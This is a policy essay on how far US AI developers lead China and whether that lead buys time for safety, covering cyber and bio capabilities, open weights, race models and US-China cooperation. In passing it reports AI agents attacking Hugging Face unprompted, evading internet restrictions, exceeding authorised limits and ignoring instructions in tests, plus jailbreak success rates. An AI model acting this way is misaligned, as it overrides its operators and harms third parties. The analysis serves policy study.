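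GLM-5.3 therefore seems to be about as good as Mythos Preview at writing attacks on known flaws. It hasn't been shown to match Mythos Preview at taking over networks, and no Chinese model had matched Mythos Preview in general ability by December. American companies had also made further progress by August. Mythos 5, Anthropic's newer restricted model, scored 78% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own results, and CAISI still put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems.

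GLM-5.3 also shows how suddenly a trailing developer can reach a dangerous capability. In July, Kimi K3 did not achieve full control on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best American models did on 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain this. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would get few examples of such work. If that was the obstacle, it didn't last long. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and gained its new skills from further post-training on longer and more varied tasks.

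### Biology and chemistry

The best AI models overtook PhD-level experts on UK AISI's open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and now beat them by up to 60%. They are also better than these experts at writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. UK AISI doesn't name the models, but the best ones at the time were American.

Chinese models have overtaken the American models of 2024 in general ability, so they may well have passed the same expert baseline. CAISI's science results are consistent with this. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, compared with 79.0% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for Mythos Preview. But the ability to answer exam questions is far from enough to make a pathogen, which also takes equipment, materials and practical skill.

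CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them than American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so this is evidence of weaker safeguards rather than dangerous knowledge. A better test would measure whether untrained people can do more in a laboratory with a Chinese model's help than without it. No one has published such a test, so any figure for China's lag in this field is a guess.

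### Why published weights matter

A company that runs its own model can ban a customer, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these options. Anyone can keep a copy, run it unmonitored and alter it so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers made such a version of GLM-5.3, and that it could still do most of its normal tasks.

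When a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, Russia, Iran and criminal groups can get them the same day, although they still need the hardware to run the model. Within days of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help them, according to a security consultant quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). An agreement with Beijing on when to publish weights could therefore reduce risks from many groups that would never sign one themselves.

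Defenders benefit from open models too. Hugging Face used them to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Z.ai argues that a few American companies shouldn't control the best defensive tools, and has offered to check selected open-source projects for flaws. The argument is reasonable, especially for small teams that Anthropic would never invite into a restricted programme, but attackers can still use the same model.

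### Safeguards and testing

The safeguards on Chinese models are uneven. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but none of the ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards also didn't stop it from attempting offensive work. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly available attack that tried to hijack it with instructions hidden in emails, calendars or documents, but it was less robust than American models against attacks designed specifically for it.

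Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 would have several new layers of protection, and that only verified users would get its most sensitive cyber functions. It delayed the public release by two weeks for more safety work. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that as far as they knew, this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

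The extra protection doesn't seem to have achieved much. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that never worked on Claude. Anthropic may have trained Claude to resist these particular techniques, so a neutral tester might have found a smaller difference. The GTG-1002 hackers also got past American safeguards.

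CAISI's comparison is also slightly unfair because the American models had their filters switched on, while CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai or DeepSeek might add to their online services. That is the right comparison for judging what an attacker could do with a downloaded model, but it may understate how well Z.ai protects its online service.

Anthropic was more cautious than Z.ai about release. It gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations and restricts Mythos 5 in the same way, while the public gets a version with cyber safeguards. Outside testers can partly make up for a developer's haste if they work quickly. UK AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 a week after its announcement and four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1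 within a week of its release, but that indecision at the Commerce Department held up the results for months.

### What defenders can do with six months

A lag gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic deliberately used that time in Project Glasswing, letting about 50 partners use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. By 22 May, six and a half weeks after the announcement, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

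Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic estimated that its scans of more than 1,000 projects had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. It had reported 530 to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

At that rate, maintainers would fix about 300 flaws in six months, or 8% of the total. This estimate is probably too low, because many of the reports were only a few weeks old and Anthropic may have missed some repairs. If Anthropic kept reporting flaws at the same rate, and maintainers fixed every one it reported, about 2,100 would be fixed in six months, just over half the total. Anthropic has since decided to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the repaired software to users.

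A repair protects only the people who install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. The model combined the two flaws into a working attack in eight hours, which cost $20.40 and required 20 minutes of human attention. Six months is therefore most useful to companies that can repair their own software and update it automatically, and much less useful to a power station whose operators rarely update its old equipment.

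Six months would help even less against biological weapons. Governments could use the time to tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA or to stockpile protective equipment. But they wouldn't know which pathogen to prepare for, and even the Covid-19 vaccines, which scientists developed unusually quickly, took most of a year. Advance warning also does little for dissidents whose government gets better surveillance software, because they can't alter the state's cameras or phone networks.

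### Losing control of a follower's system

An AI system could also cause harm by acting against its operators' wishes in ways they can't stop. By September 2026, Reuters had identified at least 20 studies and evaluations of deception, hidden failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control, as some American agents had. In a milder case, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory during tests, but the model repeatedly did so to get the right answer.

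The absence of known escapes could mean that Chinese developers control their agents better, that their models are less capable, or that they disclose less. If weaker models are the reason, the threshold argument suggests that Chinese developers will have similar accidents within months of American developers. If a model's weights are open, any company that downloads it and gives it too much freedom could also cause an accident.

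Fixing security flaws in software makes it harder for an escaped AI system to break into other computers, just as it does for a human hacker, and China's chip shortage would limit how many copies of a large model could run there. But neither would keep the system under its operators' control. If American researchers found a reliable way to do that while China was still behind, Chinese developers would still have to learn about it and choose to use it.

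## Does a lead buy time for safety?

A country with a lead can slow down for safety work without losing first place. The current lead could give American companies about seven months for this, or perhaps twice as long if Chinese progress slowed along with theirs. They have used only a little of this time so far, and some researchers think the safety work will take far longer than any lead could allow.

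### How a narrow lead makes the winner careless

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of teams racing to develop the first very powerful AI. It has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
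- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).
- Δ is the lead, or the difference in capability between the best team and the second-best.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability *c* minus its level of precautions *s*. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's own *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

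Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader chooses safety *s*. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also what it can then expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore raise its safety until the two are equal, which gives the equilibrium:

leader's safety = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

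These are the resulting chances of disaster for a narrow and a wide lead:

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |

A wide lead makes the leading team much more careful. But halving the enmity between the teams helps exactly as much as doubling the lead, so relations with the rival matter even to the team that is ahead.

Knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if they know each other's as well. In the last case, a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions. With five teams, the 42% rises to 67%.

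A company's lead is its lead over its nearest rival, which for an American company is usually another American company. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Anthropic's estimate that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If OpenAI is two months behind Anthropic, a seven-month lead over China does little to stop Anthropic from cutting corners on safety. American companies would have to agree among themselves to slow down before the lead over China could buy time for safety.

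### When a wider lead is more dangerous

In this model the best team always wins, so it doesn't matter how reckless the others are. In a real race, a follower might get lucky. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) argues that a wider lead can raise the risk of disaster, because a country that is far behind has more reason to gamble. Suppose dropping its precautions gives the follower a 10% chance of winning, and its AI would cause a disaster half the time if it won. That adds a 5% risk of disaster, even if the leader is perfectly careful.

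*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also finds that information can raise or lower risk. Rivals who learn they are far apart can be more careful, while rivals who learn they are close take more risks. Mistaken beliefs about the gap should have the same effects. The reports in July 2026 that Kimi K3 had erased the American lead could have encouraged companies to cut corners on safety, even though broader tests still put China months behind.

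The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a newer model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, both sides may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader may pause while the follower races. The outcome depends on the size of the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and doubts about whether the prize exists.

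In this model, a follower stops racing at full speed if it comes to believe that a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, but having fewer chips doesn't make it stop. This is a reason to show Beijing evidence of the danger. In reality, though, chips limit how fast a follower can develop AI, so export controls could still help a leader that wants to slow down.

### How long the leader can slow down

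According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI companies couldn't slow down because adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. He was criticising the Trump administration for letting China buy more chips. By September, he thought companies had to slow down anyway.

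In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). He also cites the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out without anyone asking them to. He worries that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers.

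Researchers can also make better use of extra time now than in 2023, when models were too weak for them to learn much about deception or loss of control. Amodei believes that another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan, which he calls pacing, has three parts. Independent evaluators would work inside each leading company with roughly the access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevents such agreements. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He is not proposing a halt to training.

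In a passage Qian quotes, Amodei accepts that the lead limits how much democracies can slow down on their own, because if they slow by more than that, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible through tighter chip controls, a crackdown on distillation and better security.

If Chinese companies progress steadily at the Americans' normal speed, a seven-month lead would let American companies delay by at most seven months before China catches up. Suppose American companies slow to half their normal speed. The gap then shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 14 months. By then American companies have made seven months of progress, so they are seven months behind where they would have been. If they had stopped completely, China would have caught up after seven months, and the delay would also have been seven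 months.

Chinese companies might not keep up their speed, though. If half of their progress came from following American companies, and that half slowed in step, they would fall to 75% of the old American speed. In general:

delay gained = gap × (1 − *p*) / (*f* − *p*)

Here *p* is the leader's new speed and *f* is the follower's, both as fractions of the leader's old speed. With American companies at half speed, the results are:

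| Starting gap (months) | Follower's speed | Months until it catches up | Delay gained (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 125% | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 7 | 100% | 14 | 7 |
| 7 | 75% | 28 | 14 |
| 13 | 100% | 26 | 13 |
| 13 | 75% | 52 | 26 |

How much time a lead buys depends as much on China's speed as on the size of the lead, and nobody has measured how that speed would change if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk argues that China would slow down enough for the United States to regulate its own companies without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

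American companies could instead develop models at full speed but test them for longer before release. ChinaTalk calculates that an extra six months of testing would also delay Chinese developers' access to new models they can learn from by about six months, so the gap might hardly change. Longer testing would help prevent misuse by customers, but it would do less to prevent loss of control, because the companies would still be building more capable systems internally just as fast.

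Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the gap in months understates how much the US could slow down. The US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that computing power will increasingly replace human researchers as AI does more of the research. He considers the objection that China could pool its chips while American companies couldn't. If five American companies split the US total evenly, each would have less than twice as much computing power as a single Chinese project.

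How the lead grows also matters. If chip controls slow China by six months, American companies gain six months they can use for safety. If they instead gain the six months by working faster, they reach dangerous capabilities six months sooner, and slowing down afterwards only returns them to the original schedule.

### How far ahead is enough?

Qian spoke to people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before slowing down. When she asked how large the lead should be, none had a clear answer. Their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

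Statements from President Trump and Sacks suggest that the US might not use a lead to slow down for safety. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump says "whoever wins AI wins". Sacks said of the American lead that "every month counts", and if that is true, no lead is large enough to give up part of it for safety. But 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was in the White House, which is hard to reconcile with protecting every month of the lead.

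One reason for the vagueness is that few people have worked out what they would do with a lead. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows what pacing means or how to implement it. He thinks governments will probably try it anyway and may choose a flawed method if nobody has prepared a better one.

Anthropic says the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped chip smuggling and distillation. It doesn't claim that this would be enough, but the lead would match the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Gaining that time would require a lead of 12 to 24 months if China kept up its pace, but only six to twelve months if China slowed to 75% of its pace while American companies slowed to half of theirs.

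Under the second assumption, the current lead is already large enough for a year's delay, but with no margin for error. To answer Qian, a government could estimate how much time safety researchers need and how much China would slow down, then add a margin. The estimates would be rough, but the government would at least have a definition of "enough" that didn't change with each new Chinese model.

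Amodei (2026) returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei now says that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills to hold China back. This partly answers Qian, because it means companies can start taking precautions before the lead grows.

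In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that any achievable lead would buy enough time for safety. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

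How much a lead helps therefore depends on how hard the safety problem is. If Amodei's year or two is enough, the United States may be able to get most of that time alone. If Lifland is right, even the best case in the table, a 13-month lead against a slower China, would give it too little time, at just over two years. Neither has strong evidence for how long the research will take, since nobody has yet made a superintelligent system safe.

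### Have American companies spent their lead on safety?

OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026 after accidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent got past its internet restrictions, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

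These were real sacrifices, but OpenAI was mostly repairing controls that had failed. It would probably have had to make some of those repairs even without a lead over China.

Anthropic's clearest sacrifice was to hold back Mythos from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Nobody outside Anthropic can check how much. Anthropic could also use the model internally during that time, so its research wasn't delayed as much as the release.

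In November the company delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). According to WSOC-TV, Amodei considers this a substantial delay by AI standards and said no particular incident prompted it. He also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, and he wants a law requiring all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

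Lifland's group estimated how much these waiting periods would slow progress if companies kept to them throughout:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay to pre-training would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. These figures are middle values from very uncertain forecasts, but they show how a company can announce a six-week delay and barely slow its progress.

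Tech Trenches doubts that the delay was much of a concession. Outsiders never saw the original November date and can't see when training starts. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, to protect its weights from theft, in its stock market filing of 26 October. It also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading. The filing is some evidence that the delay was real, since false statements to investors carry legal risks, but outsiders still can't check the dates.

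Anthropic was also speeding up at the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in September. If METR is right, Anthropic has sped up overall by far more than its waiting periods have slowed it down.

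Companies will therefore accept delays of weeks or a few months for safety, but there is little sign that they would accept anything close to the seven months that China's lag might allow. Pressure from American rivals is one likely reason, as the race model predicts. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's "race to the top", its strategy of leading by example on safety, also encourages everyone to race towards superintelligence.

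### Could a large lead provoke an attack?

A country that expects its rival to become unbeatable may try to stop it first. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Brakel (2024) argues that China and Russia would probably take military action if they thought AI was about to give the United States a decisive advantage. He was replying to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the US to step up its efforts to beat China.

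*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. If one country tried to use AI to control the others, its rivals could hack its training runs or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the race undermines its own purpose, because if superintelligence would bring military dominance, the US has a reason to want it first, but China has an equally good reason to risk war to prevent that.

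Both arguments depend on the leader being close to dominance, and a lead of several months in language models is far from that. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. So far, Beijing has responded to the American lead mainly by building up Huawei and helping Chinese companies catch up. An attack on the United States would also risk nuclear retaliation, which gives Beijing a strong reason to choose almost any other response.

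The danger is greater if the lead grows to several years, or if AI research accelerates so quickly that China expects never to catch up. The danger would exist even if Chinese leaders were wrong to believe that American dominance was coming. Amodei's plan could add to their fears, because it would hold China back while American companies kept working. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre where AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. China therefore could not easily tell whether the United States was using its lead to take more care over safety or to prepare for conquest.

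## Does a lasting lead make cooperation less worthwhile?

A lead of six to twelve months only slightly reduces the value of safety engagement with China, because it delays the dangers from Chinese AI without preventing them. A lead of several years would reduce it more, mainly for people who expect the most dangerous period to be short. But a longer lead would also make engagement less risky for the United States, since leaked knowledge and broken promises would do it less harm.

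### What engagement is worth

A simple formula separates the parts:

value of engagement = chance of a Chinese AI disaster × harm × share that engagement prevents − cost

Suppose Chinese systems have a 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster over the next ten years, and engagement would prevent one in twenty such disasters. Engagement would then be worth $5 billion, minus its cost. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a lead affects each of them differently.

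A lead lowers the chance of disaster by shortening the time that Chinese developers have a dangerous capability. Suppose American developers reach it today, Chinese developers reach it later, and the risk in China is the same every year from then on. This is how much of the Chinese risk would remain, compared with having no lead:

| Lead | Over the next 3 years | Over the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|
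| None | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 83% | 95% |
| 12 months | 67% | 90% |
| 4 years | 0% | 60% |

The disagreement about engagement is therefore partly about timing. Anthropic says in *2028* (2026) that it expects transformative AI by 2028. Someone who agrees, and who thinks the first few years will decide everything, has good reason to want a long lead. But the current lead of about seven months removes only 19% of the risk over three years and 6% over ten.

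Near parity would be worse than the table suggests. A Chinese developer could be the first to encounter a new danger, with no American accident to learn from, and companies in both countries would feel more pressure to skip safety tests.

The harm from a disaster depends more on the type of danger than on the lead. A lead of a few months helps defenders repair software but does little against a pathogen, though several years might be enough to develop better vaccines. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) mentions that unreliable AI in Chinese weapons could start a military crisis. A lead may not help at all with that danger, because a weaker system might make more mistakes.

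Engagement could prevent a larger share of disasters as the lead grows, because the leader has more to teach. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Each side would have more to learn from the other if they were near parity, as is already the case in regulation. Sheehan (2026) points out in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that China has spent four years building a system in which developers must register and test their models.

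Engagement becomes less risky as the lead grows. Suppose an exchange accidentally saves Chinese developers two weeks of work. If the two sides were nearly level, that could decide who reaches a new capability first. It would erase about 7% of a seven-month lead and 1% of a four-year lead.

The formula leaves out the danger from American systems, which engagement could also reduce. Sheehan argues that if neither government knows what the other is doing about safety, each will assume the other is racing recklessly. American politicians can then use China as a reason not to regulate their own companies. This would be a poor excuse if China were several years behind, but it still works when the gap is seven months.

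### Getting ahead before talking

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, slow its rivals' access to hardware and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would share AI's benefits with countries that joined, until even its rivals were better off accepting the bargain than competing.

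Anthropic now applies similar reasoning to safety. It supports talks with Chinese experts but thinks such talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead, because that would give Washington more influence over Beijing. The company would also benefit commercially from tighter controls on its Chinese competitors.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument during President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. Lawder of Reuters reported his view that China was interested in discussing AI guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that there would be no discussions if China were leading. In remarks quoted in The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026), Bessent called the Chinese "substantially behind us" but said their industry was very advanced. Even with the US ahead, he wanted a protocol to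 keep criminals and terrorists from using the most powerful models.

There is little evidence that a larger lead produces better talks. The first official US–China dialogue on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, around the time of the largest gap Epoch AI has measured, fourteen months. According to *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, it failed because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats who cared more about foreign policy and chip controls. At the 2026 summit, when the gap was about half as large, the two countries agreed to set up a new dialogue. Two cases can't settle the question, but they don't support Bessent's view.

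Waiting for a larger lead can also make cooperation harder to arrange. RAND found that earlier contact between experts had helped the United States share permissive action links with the Soviet Union, while a lack of contact made it harder to share them with China and Pakistan. If AI is similar, officials who wait until they need an agreement may not know whom to call. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* adds that the two countries still have only about two dozen frontier labs, and that coordinating them will become harder as their commercial networks grow.

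Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy goes against America's own security interests. One weakness of the strategy is that military superiority through AI is useful only if the winner can control the AI, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

The entente strategy could also frighten Beijing into taking more risks. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) warns that Chinese leaders may cut corners on safety or even go to war if they think American AI threatens their rule. Brundage and Werner want Washington to make clear that it doesn't intend to destabilise the Chinese government. Beijing would find that assurance harder to believe from an entente that aims to promote democracy.

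Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies catastrophic risks, objects to the language of an AI race. He argues that it overstates the evidence that Beijing is racing to build superintelligence, makes cooperation look naive, and could help cause the race it describes. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* criticizes Amodei on related grounds, arguing that a government's repression of its own people doesn't show that it threatens other countries. These are good reasons to describe China's aims carefully. But Chinese companies are close behind, and the state-sponsored hacking Anthropic described reached well beyond China's borders, so some rivalry would remain even if people stopped calling it a race.

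A country can seek a lead without putting off talks. Brundage and Werner think export controls have slowed China, but that it will eventually have very powerful AI anyway, even if American AI remains better. They therefore favor competing and cooperating at the same time, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons.

### The case for refusing

In Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), two fellows of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reject engagement with China. They expect Beijing to offer cooperation on AI safety in return for looser technology controls, help write agreements that hold American companies back, and then break those agreements.

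The article's main evidence is China's record. In 2006 Beijing signed an agreement that put a Westinghouse reactor at the centre of its nuclear energy programme. Over the next decade, Chinese entities with government ties stole designs and personal data from Westinghouse, and by 2020 China had its own state-owned competitor. China also voted for sanctions on North Korea and then, according to the G7 and others, let banned petroleum products through. It promised to act on climate change while building record numbers of coal plants. The article also blames a Chinese laboratory for Covid-19, a claim that is still disputed.

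This record is a strong argument against giving China valuable technology or relying on promises that nobody can check, but a weaker one against exchanges that require neither. For example, American officials could explain how they classify AI accidents without giving Chinese companies anything as valuable as a reactor design.

The record is also more mixed than the article suggests. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, Beijing punished him, banned unauthorised editing of genes that children can inherit, and set up a national ethics committee. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* cites this case to argue that foreign pressure and shared standards can help, although it claims only that many of the rules now match Western ones on paper.

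None of this depends on the size of the American lead. If Beijing can't be trusted, an agreement would be at least as dangerous if China had nearly caught up as it would be now. Rejecting engagement because China is untrustworthy is therefore a different argument from rejecting it because China is behind.

### Improving safety in parallel

Sheehan proposes instead that each country make its own AI safer for its own reasons, helped by limited exchanges, with binding agreements as a bonus. By asking detailed questions, American officials could often learn whether their Chinese counterparts had thought about a danger and worked on safeguards, without having to trust their claims to take it seriously. Sheehan would use this knowledge, along with an analysis of China's interests, to judge what Beijing might do.

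*America and China Can Make AI Safer* proposes that, as a general rule, the two countries discuss how to test for dangers but not what the tests find. The two countries could compare ways of organising red teams, groups that try to break a model's safeguards, without revealing the attacks that work. They could also discuss filters and usage restrictions outside the model, but not methods that require access to its inner workings.

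DeepSeek's safeguards have plenty of room for improvement. In US government tests using a common jailbreaking method, its R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for similar American models.

But the safest knowledge to share may do the least for open-weight models, because a filter protects a company's online service but not a downloaded copy of the model. For these models, it matters more that developers test for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights and are willing to delay or cancel publication. Discussing what to test for would help. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wants mandatory tests of American models for four dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The two governments could discuss a list like that without revealing how to run the tests.

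Sheehan accepts that exchanging methods might not be enough. It works best if Chinese developers want to be careful but don't know how. If they know how but prefer to release their models quickly, the exchange won't change much.

### Which topics give away capability

Many safety techniques also make models more useful, which is a serious objection to sharing them. RAND cites training on human ratings, which can make a model follow either American values or Communist Party ideology. It also notes that research into how models work internally has inspired more efficient designs, which would especially help Chinese developers who are short of chips.

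RAND therefore prefers non-technical subjects, such as risk management, incident reporting and running a safety institute. Bucknall and his co-authors, in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compare four areas of technical work. They ask whether cooperation in each would advance AI in general, help the rival in particular, reveal other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They consider verification and protocols easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations:

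| Area | Main danger | Way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, or checking claims about AI systems and chips | Inspectors learn secrets, or a rival builds in a way to fake compliance | Check only agreed facts and develop the tools in the open |
| Protocols, or written rules and good practice | A government shapes the rules to suit its own companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
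| Shared infrastructure, such as software and computing power | A rival uses it to build better models | Restrict its use, or share only general testing software |
| Evaluations, or tests of what models can do | Methods of bringing out dangerous abilities also help improve them | Avoid sensitive abilities and work on making tests reliable |

RAND disagrees with Bucknall and colleagues mainly about verification, which is technical but can reveal fairly little. For example, a system can confirm how much computing power a company used without showing what the company did with it. Categories such as verification and evaluation are only a first guide, because one evaluation can be harmless and another dangerous.

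The two governments could safely share incident reports. They could agree to count any AI agent's escape from its test environment as an incident. A report would include when it happened, how serious it was, which type of control failed and whether the developer had contained it. It would leave out the model's weights, the instructions it received and the code it used to escape. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for instance, Chinese developers could have used such a report to isolate their own tests better without learning how to build a stronger model. The exchange could also help the United States, because all three of the Chinese AI regulations that RAND examined already required some form of incident reporting.

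A joint hacking test is an example of unsafe cooperation. Suppose American researchers shared a private collection of software flaws, a program that scores attempted attacks, and the prompts that get the best results from a model. A Chinese developer could run its model on each flaw hundreds of times, keep the attacks that scored well and train the model on them. This is a realistic worry, since Z.ai credits further training for GLM-5.3's hacking skills. If some of the flaws were still unrepaired, the collection would also give the Chinese government new ways into Western computers.

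Some work falls between these cases. Researchers can measure whether AI helps people make dangerous substances by giving volunteers a harmless substitute task in a secure laboratory. Under the proposal in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, the two countries could discuss laboratory security and the choice of substitute tasks, but not the methods experts use to get the most help from a model.

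Sheehan suggests that the United States should probably want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. RAND also worries that better "seatbelts and brakes" might encourage China to move faster with AI. American officials refused to share permissive action links with Pakistan partly because they feared Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness. Sheehan's numbers are only illustrative, but if each use of an AI system became 25% less risky, the benefit would disappear once China used the system a third more often (0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1). A safety technique that made the Chinese armed forces trust AI with many more weapons could therefore do more harm than good.

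Secrecy doesn't protect a technique for long. RAND accepts that China's skilled researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, though it thinks a delay of even a few months could matter. American and Chinese researchers also write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, so a few careful official meetings would add little to the knowledge already shared.

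### Cheating

The best agreements to start with are ones that would be hard to break in secret. A good example is a promise not to publish the weights of models above a certain level of hacking skill. If Z.ai published such a model, anyone could download and test it the same day. Beijing could still dispute the test results or claim that the weights had leaked, but it couldn't hide the publication.

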